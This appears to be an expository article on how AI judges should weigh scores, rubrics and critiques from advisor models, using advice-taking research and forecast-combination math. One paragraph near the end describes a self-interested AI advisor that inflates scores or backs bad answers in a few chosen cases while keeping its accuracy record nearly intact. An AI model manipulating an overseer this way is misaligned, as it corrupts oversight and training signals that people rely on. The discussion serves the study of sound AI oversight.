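# When AI overseers should use or discard evaluation advice from other models

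## AI judges and the advice they receive

An AI judge is a language model that evaluates the output of another model. The judge reads a task, one or more answers and some grading instructions, then returns a verdict, which can be a score, a label such as "correct", or a choice between answers. Developers use AI judges to replace or supplement human raters, who cost more and work more slowly. The model that gives the final verdict is the overseer, or the judge.

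Some judges receive evaluation advice from another model, the advisor, before they decide. This advice can be a score, a list of criteria or a critique. Sound advice can make a judge more accurate than it is alone. But a judge that trusts every advisor may do worse than one with no advisor, because poor advice can lower its accuracy.

### What judges do and where their verdicts go

*JudgeStealer* (2026) describes a few standard forms of verdict. In pointwise evaluation, the judge scores a single answer. In pairwise evaluation, it reads two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one, or sometimes declares a tie. A pairwise judge is usually tested on preference pairs, each made up of two answers to one prompt and a label marking the better one.

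Some verdicts serve as test results. Anthropic has used Petri, an open-source toolbox, in its alignment assessment of every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5. An auditor model simulates scenarios that could bring out deception, sycophancy or help with harmful requests, and a judge model scores the transcripts for misaligned behaviour. Other verdicts serve as filters. *From Generation to Judgment* (2024), a survey of the field, describes judges that screen synthetic training data. In commercial systems, a judge may decide whether a draft passes or goes back for revision.

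A verdict can also feed directly into training. A reward model is a model whose judgments serve as the training signal for another model. The classic kind learns from preference pairs to give each answer a single number, with no explanation, and training then pushes the other model towards answers with higher numbers. A general-purpose language model with grading instructions can do the same job. The choice of judge matters a good deal. *Judging the Judges* (Liu, Harrington and colleagues, 2026) trained one small model on medical and scientific questions with five different judges in turn, and changing only the judge produced a substantial spread in the results.

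Some of a judge's mistakes also do more harm in training than others. When a judge accepts a bad answer (a false positive), the reward teaches the model to repeat the fault, whereas rejecting a good answer (a false negative) only withholds a reward that the answer had earned. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) stress this asymmetry in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*. It is one reason to look at which errors a piece of advice causes as well as how many.

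How much help a judge needs depends on the judge and the task. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) compared 21 judges, including the leading models of April 2026, over about 541,000 judgments. On JudgeBench, a set of 350 items with objectively correct labels, the judges' accuracy ranged from 64.5% to 96.4%. Skill on one benchmark carried over poorly to another. Llama 3.3 70B, for example, ranked fifth on a test of human preferences but twentieth on JudgeBench. Some judges also had a strong position bias. Qwen 3 8B, a small model, favoured one position about 69% of the time, even though every pair appeared in both orders and an unbiased judge would have chosen each position half the time.

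A judge that is right 65% of the time makes many errors that advice could correct. A judge that is right 96% of the time makes only four errors per 100 cases, and bad advice could lead it to get any of the other 96 wrong.

Some AI judges are much weaker than the models they oversee. In one pairing that Elasky and colleagues studied, the model that wrote the answers could solve 62.5% of a set of abstract logic puzzles, while the judge could solve 12.5%. Checking an answer may be easier than finding one, but there is good reason to give such a judge a second opinion.

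### Three kinds of advice

An invented case shows how the kinds of advice differ. A user asks, "I take warfarin, a blood thinner. Can I take ibuprofen for a headache?" Answer A is long and well organised. It gives the usual dose, recommends taking the tablets with food and says a day or two of ibuprofen is fine. Answer B, in three sentences, warns that taking ibuprofen with warfarin raises the risk of serious bleeding, suggests paracetamol instead and recommends calling a pharmacist. Answer B is better, and without any advice the judge slightly favours it.

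An advisor may return only a verdict or score, such as eight points for answer A and three for answer B. If the judge prefers B, the score doesn't show why the advisor rated A higher. The advisor may have relevant information about drug interactions, or it may just give higher scores to long, tidy answers. The judge can review both answers again, but it has no reasoning or evidence from the advisor to check, so the only sound basis for deferring is the advisor's past record.

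An AI judge may well defer to another score without good reason. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) had eight models score texts from 0 to 5. In one condition, they added a note saying that the text was a revised attempt and giving a prior score, which they had drawn at random from below the pass mark. With the note, seven of the eight models gave the same texts lower scores on average, though nobody had offered the prior score as advice. Developers often chain evaluations together in ways that leave earlier scores in a judge's input, so these scores can influence a judge without anyone intending it.

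A **rubric** is a list of criteria, often yes/no questions, against which the judge assesses an output. In *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, Chen, Han and colleagues (2026) call for criteria that are explicit, organised, separable from one another and open to independent checking. A rubric changes what the judge looks for without naming a winner. For the warfarin question, a good rubric might include whether the answer addresses the interaction between the two drugs and whether it offers a safer painkiller. A judge using those criteria is unlikely to pick A.

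Now take a different rubric with three questions: does the answer give a dose, explain how to take the tablets, and say how long to take them? Answer A meets all three criteria and Answer B meets none. The judge can answer every question correctly and still choose the dangerous answer, because the error lies in the choice of questions. A bad rubric is harder to notice than a bad verdict because it never openly contradicts the judge and each item looks reasonable by itself. To catch the error, the judge would have to ask whether these are the things that matter for this patient and whether something is missing.

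Rubrics written by experts reduce the danger but take a lot of work to write. For HealthBench, a medical benchmark that Chen and colleagues describe, 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for 5,000 dialogues, or nearly ten per dialogue. Developers therefore have models write the criteria, sometimes with a person involved. *ClinAlign* (2026), for example, compares rubrics drafted by a model with versions that physicians revised.

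A **critique** is a written argument about what is right or wrong in a particular output, and a model that writes critiques for a judge is a **critic**. A useful critique of Answer A would point out that the answer allows ibuprofen without mentioning bleeding. The judge may have missed this omission at first but can confirm it by rereading the answer.

A critique can mislead by inventing a fault or by exaggerating a minor one. If the critic objects that Answer B recommends aspirin, the judge needs only to reread B to see that it doesn't. An exaggerated fault is harder to detect. The critic might object that paracetamol can also strengthen the effect of warfarin. This is true with regular use over several days, but for a single headache it matters far less than the bleeding risk that Answer A leaves out. Rereading the answers won't show that the objection is out of proportion, so the judge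 needs enough medical knowledge to recognize it.

Elasky and colleagues cite earlier work in which critiques by models helped people find flaws in summaries and computer code, but the critics also reported problems that did not exist. They advise judges to treat a critique as a claim to verify. A judge that treats it as testimony instead reduces the whole argument to "the critic disagrees" and discards the part it could have checked, which makes the critique worth no more than a bare verdict.

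### Measuring how far a judge follows advice

Psychologists measured how people use advice long before AI judges existed. In a judge-advisor system, a design that dates from 1995 work by Janet Sniezek and Timothy Buckley, a person acting as judge makes an estimate, sees an advisor's estimate, and then gives a final one. Bailey, Leon and colleagues (2022), in *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making*, note that the advice may come from one person, several people or an algorithm, and that the advisor doesn't have to argue for it.

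*Effects of distance between initial estimates and advice on advice utilization* (Schultze, Rakotoarisoa and Schulz-Hardt, 2015) reports an experiment in which 27 students each estimated the distance in kilometres between 60 pairs of European capitals. After each estimate, the student saw advice attributed to a skilled earlier participant, though a computer had actually produced it by shifting the student's own estimate by between 5% and 75%. The student then estimated the distance again. Because the experimenters chose the gap between estimate and advice, they could measure exactly how much of it each student closed.

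That share is the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

*Decline, Adopt, or Compromise* (Himmelstein and Budescu, 2022) gives an example in which the first estimate is 150, the advice is 163 and the final estimate is 155. The judge moved 5 of the 13 units between the first estimate and the advice, so the weight on the advice is 5/13, or about 0.38. The final estimate is therefore a weighted average, 0.38 times the advice plus 0.62 times the first estimate. A weight of 0 means that the judge ignored the advice, and 1 means that the judge adopted it outright. Researchers usually change the rare values outside this range to 0 or 1, whichever is closer. If the advice equals the first estimate, the weight is undefined because its denominator is zero.

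The weight given to advice measures how far the judge moved toward it, but not whether the move was wise. If the true value in the worked case is 160, the first estimate was off by 10, the advice by 3 and the final estimate by 5, so the judge should have moved further. If the true value is 148, the errors are 2, 15 and 7, and the judge should have kept the first estimate. Over many trials, one can calculate which weight would have given the smallest errors and compare it with the weight people use, which is typically too low.

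Love, Gronau and colleagues (2024) point out in *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* that a mean weight of 0.3 could come from a person who always moves 30% of the way towards the advice, or from one who ignores it on 70% of trials and adopts it completely on the rest. Advice can also have an effect when its weight is zero. The students in the capitals experiment seldom changed their own figure when the advice was close to it, but they became more confident in that figure.

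### When the advice is not a number

The formula needs three numbers on one scale, but a judge choosing between Answer A and Answer B can only stay or switch. For decisions like this, *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) counts outcomes in the cases where judge and advisor disagree and one of them is right. A judge that started out right can keep its answer or switch to the wrong one, and a judge that started out wrong can accept the correction or refuse it. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) call following bad advice over-reliance and refusing good advice under-reliance. They warn that a raw rate of agreement with the advisor shows neither. If the advisor is nearly always right, agreement will be high even if the judge never checks anything.

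Rubrics fit the formula even less well. The formula subtracts the judge's first estimate from the advice value, but a rubric question such as "Does the answer address the drug interaction?" has no such value because it doesn't answer "Which is better, A or B?" A critique may lean towards one side, but it has no position on a scale either. Researchers can instead run the same judge on the same labelled cases with and without the advice, and compare its accuracy.

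Kawabata and Sugawara (2026), in *C2*, use this method on preference pairs. The judge is given no rubric, a random one, a good one or a bad one, and the bad ones lower its accuracy below the level without any rubric. They also measure a rubric's effect on a single pair by subtracting the probability the judge assigns to the correct verdict without the rubric from the probability it assigns with the rubric. A positive difference means that the rubric moved the judge towards the correct verdict, even if the final choice stayed the same. This is the closest equivalent to the weight of advice for rubrics, though it measures benefit and harm, while the weight of advice measures only movement.

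Advice degrades oversight when the judge is less accurate with it than without it. For example, a judge might get 70 of 100 pairs right alone. If advice corrects 12 of its 30 mistakes but turns 18 of its 70 correct verdicts into mistakes, it gets only 64 right. Counting only the 12 corrections would make the advisor look helpful, so the definition also counts the new mistakes. It applies to a set of cases as a whole, so one changed verdict isn't enough to make an advisor harmful or useful.

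Advice can make a judge worse without changing its overall accuracy. If advice leads a judge to accept ten more bad answers and reject ten fewer good ones, its total number of errors stays the same. But if the verdicts are used to train another model, the result may well be worse, because the extra false positives reward faults. A careful comparison therefore reports false positives and false negatives separately.

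All of this requires labels, which an overseer doesn't have in practice. When it compares the two answers about warfarin, it can't look up whether the advisor is right. It has to decide how much weight to give the advice from what it can know beforehand: its own accuracy, the advisor's accuracy, and whatever it can check in the advice. What should determine that weight, and when should it be zero?

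## How much weight advice deserves

The best weight for numerical advice depends on how large the judge's and the advisor's errors usually are and how strongly those errors are correlated. The formula for this weight comes from a 1969 paper by J. M. Bates and Clive Granger on combining two forecasts. *Combining forecasts* (Clemen, 1989) reports that most forecasters regard that paper as a founding work on the subject. Yes/no verdicts need a different calculation, because a judge can't move part of the way from yes to no.

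### The best weight for a number

Suppose a judge and an advisor score the same essays without seeing their true marks. Each one's error on an essay is its score minus the true mark. Let s_J be the spread (standard deviation) of the judge's errors over many essays, s_A the spread of the advisor's errors, and r the correlation between the two sets of errors. If r is 0, the judge's error on an essay doesn't help predict the advisor's. If r is close to 1, they nearly always miss in the same direction. Assume for now that neither is biased, so each one's errors average zero.

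A judge that gives the advice weight w ends up with an error equal to (1 − w) times its own error plus w times the advisor's. Squaring this sum and averaging over many essays gives

expected squared error = (1 − w)²·s_J² + w²·s_A² + 2w(1 − w)·r·s_J·s_A

At w = 0 only s_J² remains, which is the error of the judge alone. Setting the slope of the curve to zero gives the weight with the smallest error:

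w* = (s_J² − r·s_J·s_A) / (s_J² + s_A² − 2r·s_J·s_A)

The numerator is the judge's error variance minus the covariance between the judge's and the advisor's errors. The denominator is the variance of the difference between their estimates.

If a judge's errors have a standard deviation of 1 and an advisor's independent errors have a standard deviation of 2, the best weight for the advisor's score is 1/(1 + 4) = 0.2. This lowers the expected squared error from 1 to 0.64 + 0.16 = 0.8. Even advice this noisy helps a little, because the advisor's errors sometimes cancel the judge's. But if the judge gives the two scores equal weight, the expected squared error rises to 0.25 + 1 = 1.25, which is worse than ignoring the advice.

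If r is instead 0.5, the numerator becomes 1 − 0.5 × 1 × 2 = 0, so the advice deserves no weight. The advisor is as accurate as before, but its errors no longer cancel enough of the judge's to make up for their size. In general, as Claeskens, Magnus and colleagues show in *The forecast combination puzzle*, the best weight lies between 0 and 1 only if r is below the ratio of the smaller spread to the larger, which here is 1/2.

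At r = 0.7 the formula gives a negative weight, about −0.18, which means the judge should move its score away from the advisor's. If the two share most of their errors and the advisor's are larger, an advisor's score above the judge's suggests that both are too high. Few judges should use negative weights in practice, however. Radchenko, Vasnev and Wang found that negative weights arise when forecasts are highly correlated, and that estimates of the weights are then very unstable. Replacing the negative weight with zero makes the estimates more stable.

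The same algebra shows how far a judge can overshoot. Collecting the terms in w turns the expected squared error into

s_J² − D·w·(2w* − w)

where D is the denominator of the formula for w*. When w* is positive, the amount subtracted is positive for any weight between 0 and 2w*, so every such weight beats ignoring the advice. Beyond 2w* the advice does harm. The table shows how quickly this limit shrinks as the advisor gets worse, with the judge's own spread fixed at 1.

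| Advisor's spread | Best weight, r = 0 | Squared error at best weight | Squared error with averaging | Advice helps below a weight of | Best weight, r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.20 | 0.31 | no limit up to 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.80 | 1.25 | 0.4 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.90 | 2.50 | 0.2 | −0.07 |

If a judge always moved 30% of the way towards independent advice, its squared error would fall to 0.58 with the advisor in the second row and to 0.85 with the one in the third, but rise to 1.30 with the last advisor.

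If the advisor is at least as accurate as the judge, 2w* is 1 or more, whatever the correlation. Overweighting the advice then wastes some of the gain but can't leave the judge worse off than it was alone, as it can with a weaker advisor. Giving too little weight only forgoes some of the gain, so a judge that knows little about an independent advisor can still safely give it a small weight. A weight of 0.1 helps as long as the advisor's spread is less than about 4.4 times the judge's.

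A constant bias lowers the best weight further. If the advisor's scores are too high by b on average, the expected squared error grows by w²b², and b² joins the denominator of w*. For the independent advisor with a spread of 2, a bias of two points cuts the best weight from 0.2 to about 0.11 and the limit from 0.4 to about 0.22. A judge that knows about the bias can subtract two points from every score and return to 0.2. If the judge has the same bias, every mixture of the two scores is also two points too high, whatever the weight.

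When an overseer compares two answers, an advisor's bias matters only if it affects them differently. An advisor that gives every answer two extra points still ranks them correctly, but one that gives two extra points only to long answers would favour the dangerous answer in the warfarin example.

### Averaging, choosing or weighting

A judge rarely knows the spreads and the correlation, so it may prefer a simpler strategy, such as taking the plain average. Larrick and Soll (2006), in *Intuitions About Combining Opinions*, explain the appeal of averaging with what they call bracketing, which happens when two estimates fall on opposite sides of the truth. If the true value is 100 and the estimates are 90 and 120, the errors are 10 and 20, but the average, 105, is off by only 5. If the estimates are 110 and 120, the average is off by 15, which is the mean of the two errors. The average's error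 is never larger than that mean, and it is smaller whenever the estimates bracket the truth. But the average can still be less accurate than the better estimate, which is why averaging hurt the judge in the worked case.

How often two estimates bracket the truth, with one too high and the other too low, depends heavily on the questions. Schultze, Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt (2019) paired people's first estimates at random in *Why dyads heed advice less than individuals do*. On questions that people overestimated about as often as they underestimated, 49% of pairs bracketed the truth, close to the 50% expected of independent estimates. On questions where nearly everyone erred in the same direction, only 1% did, so averaging would rarely cancel errors.

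Another simple strategy is to choose either the first estimate or the advice, whichever seems more accurate. Jack Soll and Richard Larrick compared choosing with averaging in 2009. Their model accounts for the difference in ability between judge and advisor, the judge's chance of detecting that difference, and how much information the two have in common. Averaging works better in most situations. Choosing works better when the difference in ability is large and easy to see, and its advantage grows if the judge and advisor have the same bias.

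*The effectiveness of imperfect weighting in advice taking* (Bednarik and Schultze, 2015) adds unequal weighting to the comparison, for independent and unbiased errors. If the judge's error variance is 1 and the advisor's is m, the expected squared error is 1 for keeping the first estimate, m for adopting the advice, (1 + m)/4 for averaging, and m/(1 + m) for the best weight. Averaging beats adopting the advice when m is above 1/3. It beats keeping the first estimate when m is below 3, meaning the advisor's standard deviation is less than about 1.7 times the judge's. At m = 2, the expected squared error is 0.75 for averaging, 1 for keeping the first estimate, and 0.67 for the best weight.

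The best weight, w*, always does at least as well as either simple strategy, but the judge has to know m to find it. Because the error curve is symmetric around w*, a judge who is wrong about m still beats averaging exactly when the chosen weight is closer to w* than 0.5 is. In the worked case, where w* is 0.2, any weight from 0 up to 0.5 beats averaging. If w* is 0.45, only weights between 0.4 and 0.5 do, and the most a judge could gain is tiny.

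Bednarik and Schultze give the example of a judge whose error is 50% larger than the advisor's and who misjudges the difference in ability by 50% in either direction. If "error" means spread, the best weight on the advice is 0.69 and the judge will use 0.60 or 0.82. Both are closer to the best weight than the 0.5 used in averaging, so weighting is still better. If "error" means variance, the best weight is 0.6 and the same misjudgment can produce a weight of 0.75, which is worse than averaging, so weighting has a thinner margin over averaging than the example suggests.

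An estimated weight varies with the sample used to estimate it. Claeskens and colleagues show that, when this variation is independent of the two estimates being combined, it increases the expected squared error by the variance of the weight times the variance of the gap between the estimates. In the worked case, the gap has a variance of 5. If estimated weights scatter around 0.2 with a standard deviation of 0.1, the expected squared error rises from 0.80 to 0.85. At a standard deviation of 0.2, the judge gains nothing from using the advice, and at 0.3 the judge does no better than by averaging the two estimates.

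Supposedly optimal weights often do worse than a plain average on new data, a result forecasters call the forecast combination puzzle. *Corrected Forecast Combinations* (2026) still treats this as normal and proposes a correction. A judge with one advisor has an easier task than a forecaster with twenty models because it needs only one weight. That weight becomes less stable if the judge must also estimate the correlation between its errors and the advisor's. Claeskens and colleagues cite earlier work that advises forecasters to ignore correlations when they estimate weights. But if the judge and advisor share errors, ignoring the correlation gives a poor advisor too much weight, and estimating it badly may be no better.

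Elaborate weights also brought little benefit in tests on panels of AI judges. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), weighting each judge's vote by its accuracy raised the panel's accuracy from 72.0% to 72.2% on MNLI, a set of questions about whether one sentence follows from another. Weights based on the correlations between judges helped on one benchmark and did worse than a simple majority vote on another.

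### Combining two verdicts

Suppose a judge picks the better of two answers 70% of the time and an advisor does so 80% of the time. Suppose also that their errors are independent and that each answer is equally likely beforehand to be the better one. In 100 cases, both are right in 56 and both are wrong in 6, so when they agree, they are right in 56 of 62 cases, or about 90%. They disagree in the other 38 cases. The advisor is right in 24 of those, or about 63%, and the judge is right in the other 14.

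The general rule weights each vote by the log-odds that the voter is right and picks the answer with the larger total. An advisor with 80% accuracy has odds of 4 to 1, so its vote has a weight of 1.39, the natural logarithm of 4. The judge's odds are 7 to 3, which gives its vote a weight of 0.85. Adding logarithms is the same as multiplying odds, which is how independent pieces of evidence combine. Berend and Kontorovich (2013), in *Consistency of weighted majority votes*, credit Shmuel Nitzan and Jacob Paroush with proving in 1982 that no other rule makes fewer errors, provided that the votes are independent and their accuracies are known.

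With only two voters, the one with the larger weight wins every disagreement. The best rule is to follow the advisor, which gives 56 + 24 = 80 correct verdicts in 100. The judge alone gets 70 and the advisor alone gets 80, so combining their verdicts is no better than using the advisor's. But an independent numerical estimate always helps, because the judge can move part of the way towards it.

Adding a second advisor that is also right 70% of the time changes this, because the two weaker voters together outweigh the stronger one, 1.70 to 1.39. The three voting together are right about 83% of the time. For the same reason, Liu and Etesami (2025) warn in *Online Mixture of Experts* that learning methods which settle on the single best expert can miss a committee that outperforms each of its members.

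The judge can still use the two verdicts to decide how sure to be. An overseer might accept the 62 agreed cases, where the verdict has a 90% chance of being right, and send the other 38, where the chance is 63%, to a person. Li (2026), in *Calibrate, Don't Curate*, tested this use of weak judges on four benchmarks. With labelled examples to correct the combined probabilities, keeping all the judges usually gave better probabilities than keeping only the most accurate ones. Without that correction, dropping the weak judges could make the verdicts more accurate.

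Shared errors can remove even this benefit. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average error correlation of 0.56 among three leading judges from different providers, but only 0.07 between leading judges and open-weight ones. With a correlation of 0.56, both models in the example would be wrong in about 16 cases out of 100 instead of 6. When they agree, they would be right about 80% of the time, no better than the advisor alone, but the log-odds rule would still give 90%. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) says independence is often implausible for AI judges because they share training data, designs and prompt templates.

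So far the judge has been equally good at recognizing good and bad answers. Suppose instead that it checks single answers and is lenient. It accepts 90% of good answers but rejects only half of the bad ones. If half of the answers are good, it is still right 70% of the time. But when it rejects an answer, the odds are 5 to 1 that the answer is bad, since it rejects 50% of bad answers and 10% of good ones. That outweighs the advisor's 4 to 1, so the best rule is to accept an answer only if both the judge and the advisor accept it.

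Overall accuracy rises only from 80% to 81%, but the share of bad answers accepted drops from 20% to 10%, while the share of good answers rejected rises from 20% to 28%. This may be a good tradeoff for an overseer whose verdicts train another model, because accepting a bad answer rewards that model for a fault.

### What confidence in a single case adds

The judge's 70% accuracy is an average, and its accuracy may vary widely between cases. Suppose it is right 90% of the time on half of them, only guesses on the other half, and knows when it is guessing. The advisor is right 80% of the time on both halves. The judge should then keep its verdict when it is sure and follow the advisor when it would otherwise guess. This gives an accuracy of (90% + 80%)/2 = 85%, compared with 70% for the judge alone and 80% for the advisor alone.

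When the judge weighs its own verdict against the advisor's in log-odds, it uses its confidence in that particular verdict instead of its average accuracy. If there are two options and their errors are independent, the judge should switch only when the advisor is more likely to be right on that case. For example, if an advisor that is right 60% of the time disagrees, a judge that is 70% sure should keep its verdict, but one that is 55% sure should switch.

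The gain disappears if the same cases are hard for both the judge and the advisor. Suppose the advisor is right 95% of the time on the judge's easy half and 65% on the other. Its average is still 80%, but it is now more accurate than the judge on both halves, so the best rule is again to follow it everywhere. Relying on the judge's confidence lowers accuracy if that confidence is misleading. If the judge is confident in half the cases but is right 70% of the time either way, keeping its verdict in those cases brings accuracy down to 75%.

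Experiments with people show that taking the more confident person's answer can help or hurt. In *Does interaction matter?* (Bang, Fusaroli and colleagues, 2014), 29 pairs of men watched two brief displays and judged which contained a patch of slightly higher contrast. Each man answered alone and marked his confidence. The researchers then computed how well each pair would have done by always taking the more confident answer. This rule beat the better member only when the weaker member's sensitivity to contrast was above about 60% of the better one's. In less equal pairs, it did worse than the better member alone because a confident answer from the weaker man too often replaced a correct one. The threshold is lower, about 41%, in a standard model of confidence sharing described in *Haptic communication optimises joint decisions and affords implicit confidence sharing*.

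Confidence can also predict accuracy in one setting but not in another. In *Collective Intelligence Increases Diagnostic Accuracy in a General Practice Setting*, doctors' confidence was correlated with their accuracy when they diagnosed written cases, but not when they saw actors playing patients. A judge should therefore test whether its confidence predicts its accuracy on the kind of case it will face before using that confidence to overrule an advisor.

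A judge has no reason to use an advisor that is right half the time, however confident or unsure the judge is of its own verdict. The advisor's odds of being right are 1 to 1, and the logarithm of 1 is 0, so its advice gets no weight. A judge with 70% accuracy is right 70% of the time whether this advisor agrees or disagrees, so the advice carries no information. Following it can still lower the judge's accuracy. The two disagree in half of all cases, and each time the judge switches, its chance of being right drops from 70% to 30%. If it switched in a quarter of the disagreements, its overall accuracy would fall to 65%.

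When an advisor is right less than 50% of the time, its advice gets negative weight. Li points out that an advisor that is right 30% of the time is as informative as one that is right 70% of the time, because the overseer can reverse its verdicts. This works only if the advisor is reliably wrong, and in practice Li recommends filtering out advisors that stay below chance.

### What the formulas assume

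All these results treat the accuracies as known. An overseer has to estimate them from labeled cases, and a short record can be misleading. Li's method therefore adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to each record. Four correct verdicts out of five then count as odds of 2.5 to 1 instead of 4 to 1, while 80 out of 100 count as about 3.9 to 1. An advisor with no record starts at even odds and gets no weight.

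The formulas also assume that the advisor's record comes from the same kind of task as the next case. An advisor with 80% accuracy overall might be right 95% of the time on medical questions and 65% on mathematics. A judge that is right 70% of the time on both should follow the advisor on medical questions and overrule it on mathematics. If the two kinds are equally common, the judge will then be right 82.5% of the time, compared with 80% if it always follows the advisor. If the next batch is all mathematics, following the advisor lowers the judge's accuracy from 70% to 65%. Norman, Rivera and Hughes found that judges' skill on one benchmark carried over poorly to another, which suggests that such shifts in accuracy are common.

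Finally, the advisor must have no stake in the verdict. The formulas treat its errors as accidents, but an advisor that wants a particular result can choose where to err. If it knows that the judge moves 20% of the way towards its scores, it can overstate its own score by ten points to raise the final score by two. An advisor that gives verdicts instead of scores can judge honestly in 98% of cases and back a bad answer in the 2% it cares about. This lowers its measured accuracy by at most two percentage points, so its record gives the judge almost no reason to reduce its weight.

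## How people weigh advice

In most experiments, people give advice less weight than its accuracy warrants and stay too close to their own first answer, which psychologists call egocentric discounting. Yet people also move towards advice they have been told is worthless. A judge that learned to trust advice more would therefore correct the first error but make the second worse.

### Early experiments on discounting

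Harvey and Fischer (1997), in *Taking Advice*, trained people to a low, medium or high level on a judgment task, then stopped giving them feedback and offered them advice instead. The participants moved about 20–30% of the way towards the advice. The more an advisor's experience exceeded their own, the more advice they took.

Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000), in *Advice Taking in Decision Making*, found that people discounted both good and poor advice, although they gave good advice more weight. In one study, participants saw the correct answer after each question, so they could track how accurate the advice was. They still discounted it, and the results were much like those of a later study that gave no feedback.

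That later study, the first of three in *Receiving Other People's Advice* (Yaniv, 2004), shows that people lose accuracy by discounting advice. Thirty students estimated the years of 15 historical events, such as the opening of the Suez Canal. A computer then showed them each of their estimates again, next to one drawn at random from a pool of other students' answers, and asked for a final estimate. Students earned a small bonus for each final estimate with a smaller error than average, so they had a reason to use the advice well. The advisors were slightly more accurate than the students, with an average error of about 50 years compared with 56. Even so, the average weight of advice was 0.27, and 28 of the 30 students averaged less than 0.5.

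The advice still reduced the average error from 56.2 to 44.8 years, about 20%. Yaniv then used the correct dates to calculate the best weight for each answer, and these weights averaged 0.44. If the students had added the missing 0.17 to their weight on every question, their error would have fallen by only another 3–6%, which was not statistically significant.

The gain is small because the error curve is nearly flat around the best weight. If the best weight is 0.44, a judge who always uses 0.27 still gets about 85% of the possible reduction in squared error. Discounting a peer's advice a little therefore adds little error. Discounting adds more error when the advisor is much better than the judge. If the best weight is 0.8, the same judge gets only 56% of the possible reduction.

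### How much the advisor's description matters

Bailey and colleagues pooled 346 effect sizes from 129 datasets with 17,296 participants. On average, people moved 39% of the way towards the advice, somewhat further than in the early experiments. Some experiments introduced the advisor as an expert, some as a novice, and others simply as another participant. When the researchers analysed the likely influences together, only this description had a distinct effect on the average.

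People moved 32% of the way towards the advice when the advisor's description suggested low quality, 37% when it was neutral and 48% when it suggested high quality. The last column of the table shows how accurate an advisor would have to be for each weight to be the best one. The calculation sets the spread of the judge's own errors at 1 and assumes that the judge's and advisor's errors are independent and unbiased.

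| Described quality | Average weight | Weight corrected for missing studies | Advisor's spread that would justify the average weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.32 | 0.29 | 1.46 |
| Neutral | 0.37 | 0.36 | 1.30 |
| High | 0.48 | 0.41 | 1.04 |

On these assumptions, people treated a highly recommended advisor as slightly less accurate than themselves, and a poorly recommended one as having errors about one and a half times as large as their own. This range is narrow, since an advisor whose errors are half as large as the person's own deserves a weight of 0.8, and one whose errors are three times as large deserves 0.1.

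The range may be even narrower than the averages suggest, because studies with weak results are less likely to be published. When Bailey and colleagues used a standard method to estimate the missing results, the difference between low and high quality fell from 16 percentage points to 12. However, a separate test found no significant sign of missing studies in either group.

The figures don't prove that people misjudged any particular advisor. A "low-quality" advisor in one experiment might have been a fellow student whose advice deserved a weight of 0.32, and the three averages come largely from different experiments with different tasks. Bailey and colleagues could code the actual accuracy of the advice for only 35% of the effects, so they couldn't compare most weights with the weight the advice deserved. But weights this similar can be right only if the advisors differed little in accuracy.

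When the description was neutral, people moved 35% of the way towards advice on questions with a definite answer, such as the distance between two cities, and 55% on subjective or uncertain ones, such as a sales forecast. Participants' age, gender and culture made no detectable difference, though few of the studies included children or older adults.

Most of this evidence comes from laboratory experiments. *A Systematic Review of Empirical Studies on Advice-Based Decisions* (Kämmer, Choshen-Hillel and colleagues, 2023) covers 143 articles, about 82% of which used such experiments. In a typical experiment, students or other laypeople estimate quantities, see the opinion of an anonymous stranger they didn't choose to consult, and decide within minutes. Field studies follow managers who know their advisors and may take months to decide, but these studies mostly examine when and from whom managers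 seek advice.

### Declining, adopting or compromising

An average weight of 0.30 may describe very few actual decisions. Suppose people decline the advice on 50% of questions, adopt it outright on 10% and go halfway on the other 40%. The average weight is then

0.5 × 0 + 0.1 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.30

This mixture is much less accurate than always moving 30% of the way toward the advice. Suppose a judge and an advisor make independent errors, each with an expected squared error of 1. Always moving 30% of the way reduces the judge's expected squared error to 0.58. With the mixture, it stays at 1 on the 60% of questions where the judge declines or adopts the advice and falls to 0.5 on the rest, for an average of 0.80. The judge therefore gets less than half the improvement with the same average weight on the advice. Declining and adopting would do better than this only if the judge could tell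 which estimate was more accurate on a particular question.

The weights Yaniv's students used also varied widely. After rounding, the weight was 0.3 or less in 58% of their 450 answers, between 0.4 and 0.6 in 20%, and 0.7 or higher in 22%. Adding 0.17 to every weight leaves most of this variation in place, so the extra 3–6% may understate what the students would have gained by averaging every time.

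Soll and Larrick (2009) had already reported that people revise their estimates with two basic strategies, choosing one of the two numbers or averaging them. When researchers plot the weights from such experiments, they typically see three peaks: one at 0, one at 1 and one in between. Himmelstein and Budescu model this pattern as a decision in two stages. The judge first declines the advice, adopts it or compromises, and only a judge who compromises goes on to choose a weight between 0 and 1. The average weight is therefore

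chance of adopting + chance of compromising × average weight when compromising

Each part of this sum can change independently. The model estimates separately how a feature such as the distance of the advice affects the chance of each first-stage choice and how it affects the size of a compromise.

Himmelstein and Budescu reanalysed three earlier studies this way. In the experiment on distances between European capitals, students gave little weight on average to advice close to their own estimates, mainly because they declined it. Their general preference for their own figures came from the second stage, where they compromised but stayed too close to their first estimates. In another study, people had given more weight to advice from an algorithm than from other people. In the model, this difference came from the first stage, where people were more likely to adopt the algorithm's estimate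 outright. The size of their compromises didn't explain it.

*When and Why Advice-Taking Strategies Differ* (Helmer, Ventura and colleagues, 2026) applied the same kind of model to more than 100,000 observations from 49 studies. Overall, people most often compromised, and they adopted advice outright fairly rarely. But responses varied a great deal across studies and participants, and in some studies people declined advice more often than they compromised.

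The two kinds of discounting need different remedies. A judge who too often declines to use advice needs a reason to consider it, while one who compromises but moves too little needs a better estimate of the advisor's accuracy. The average weight a judge gives to advice can't show which problem the judge has.

### Moving towards useless advice

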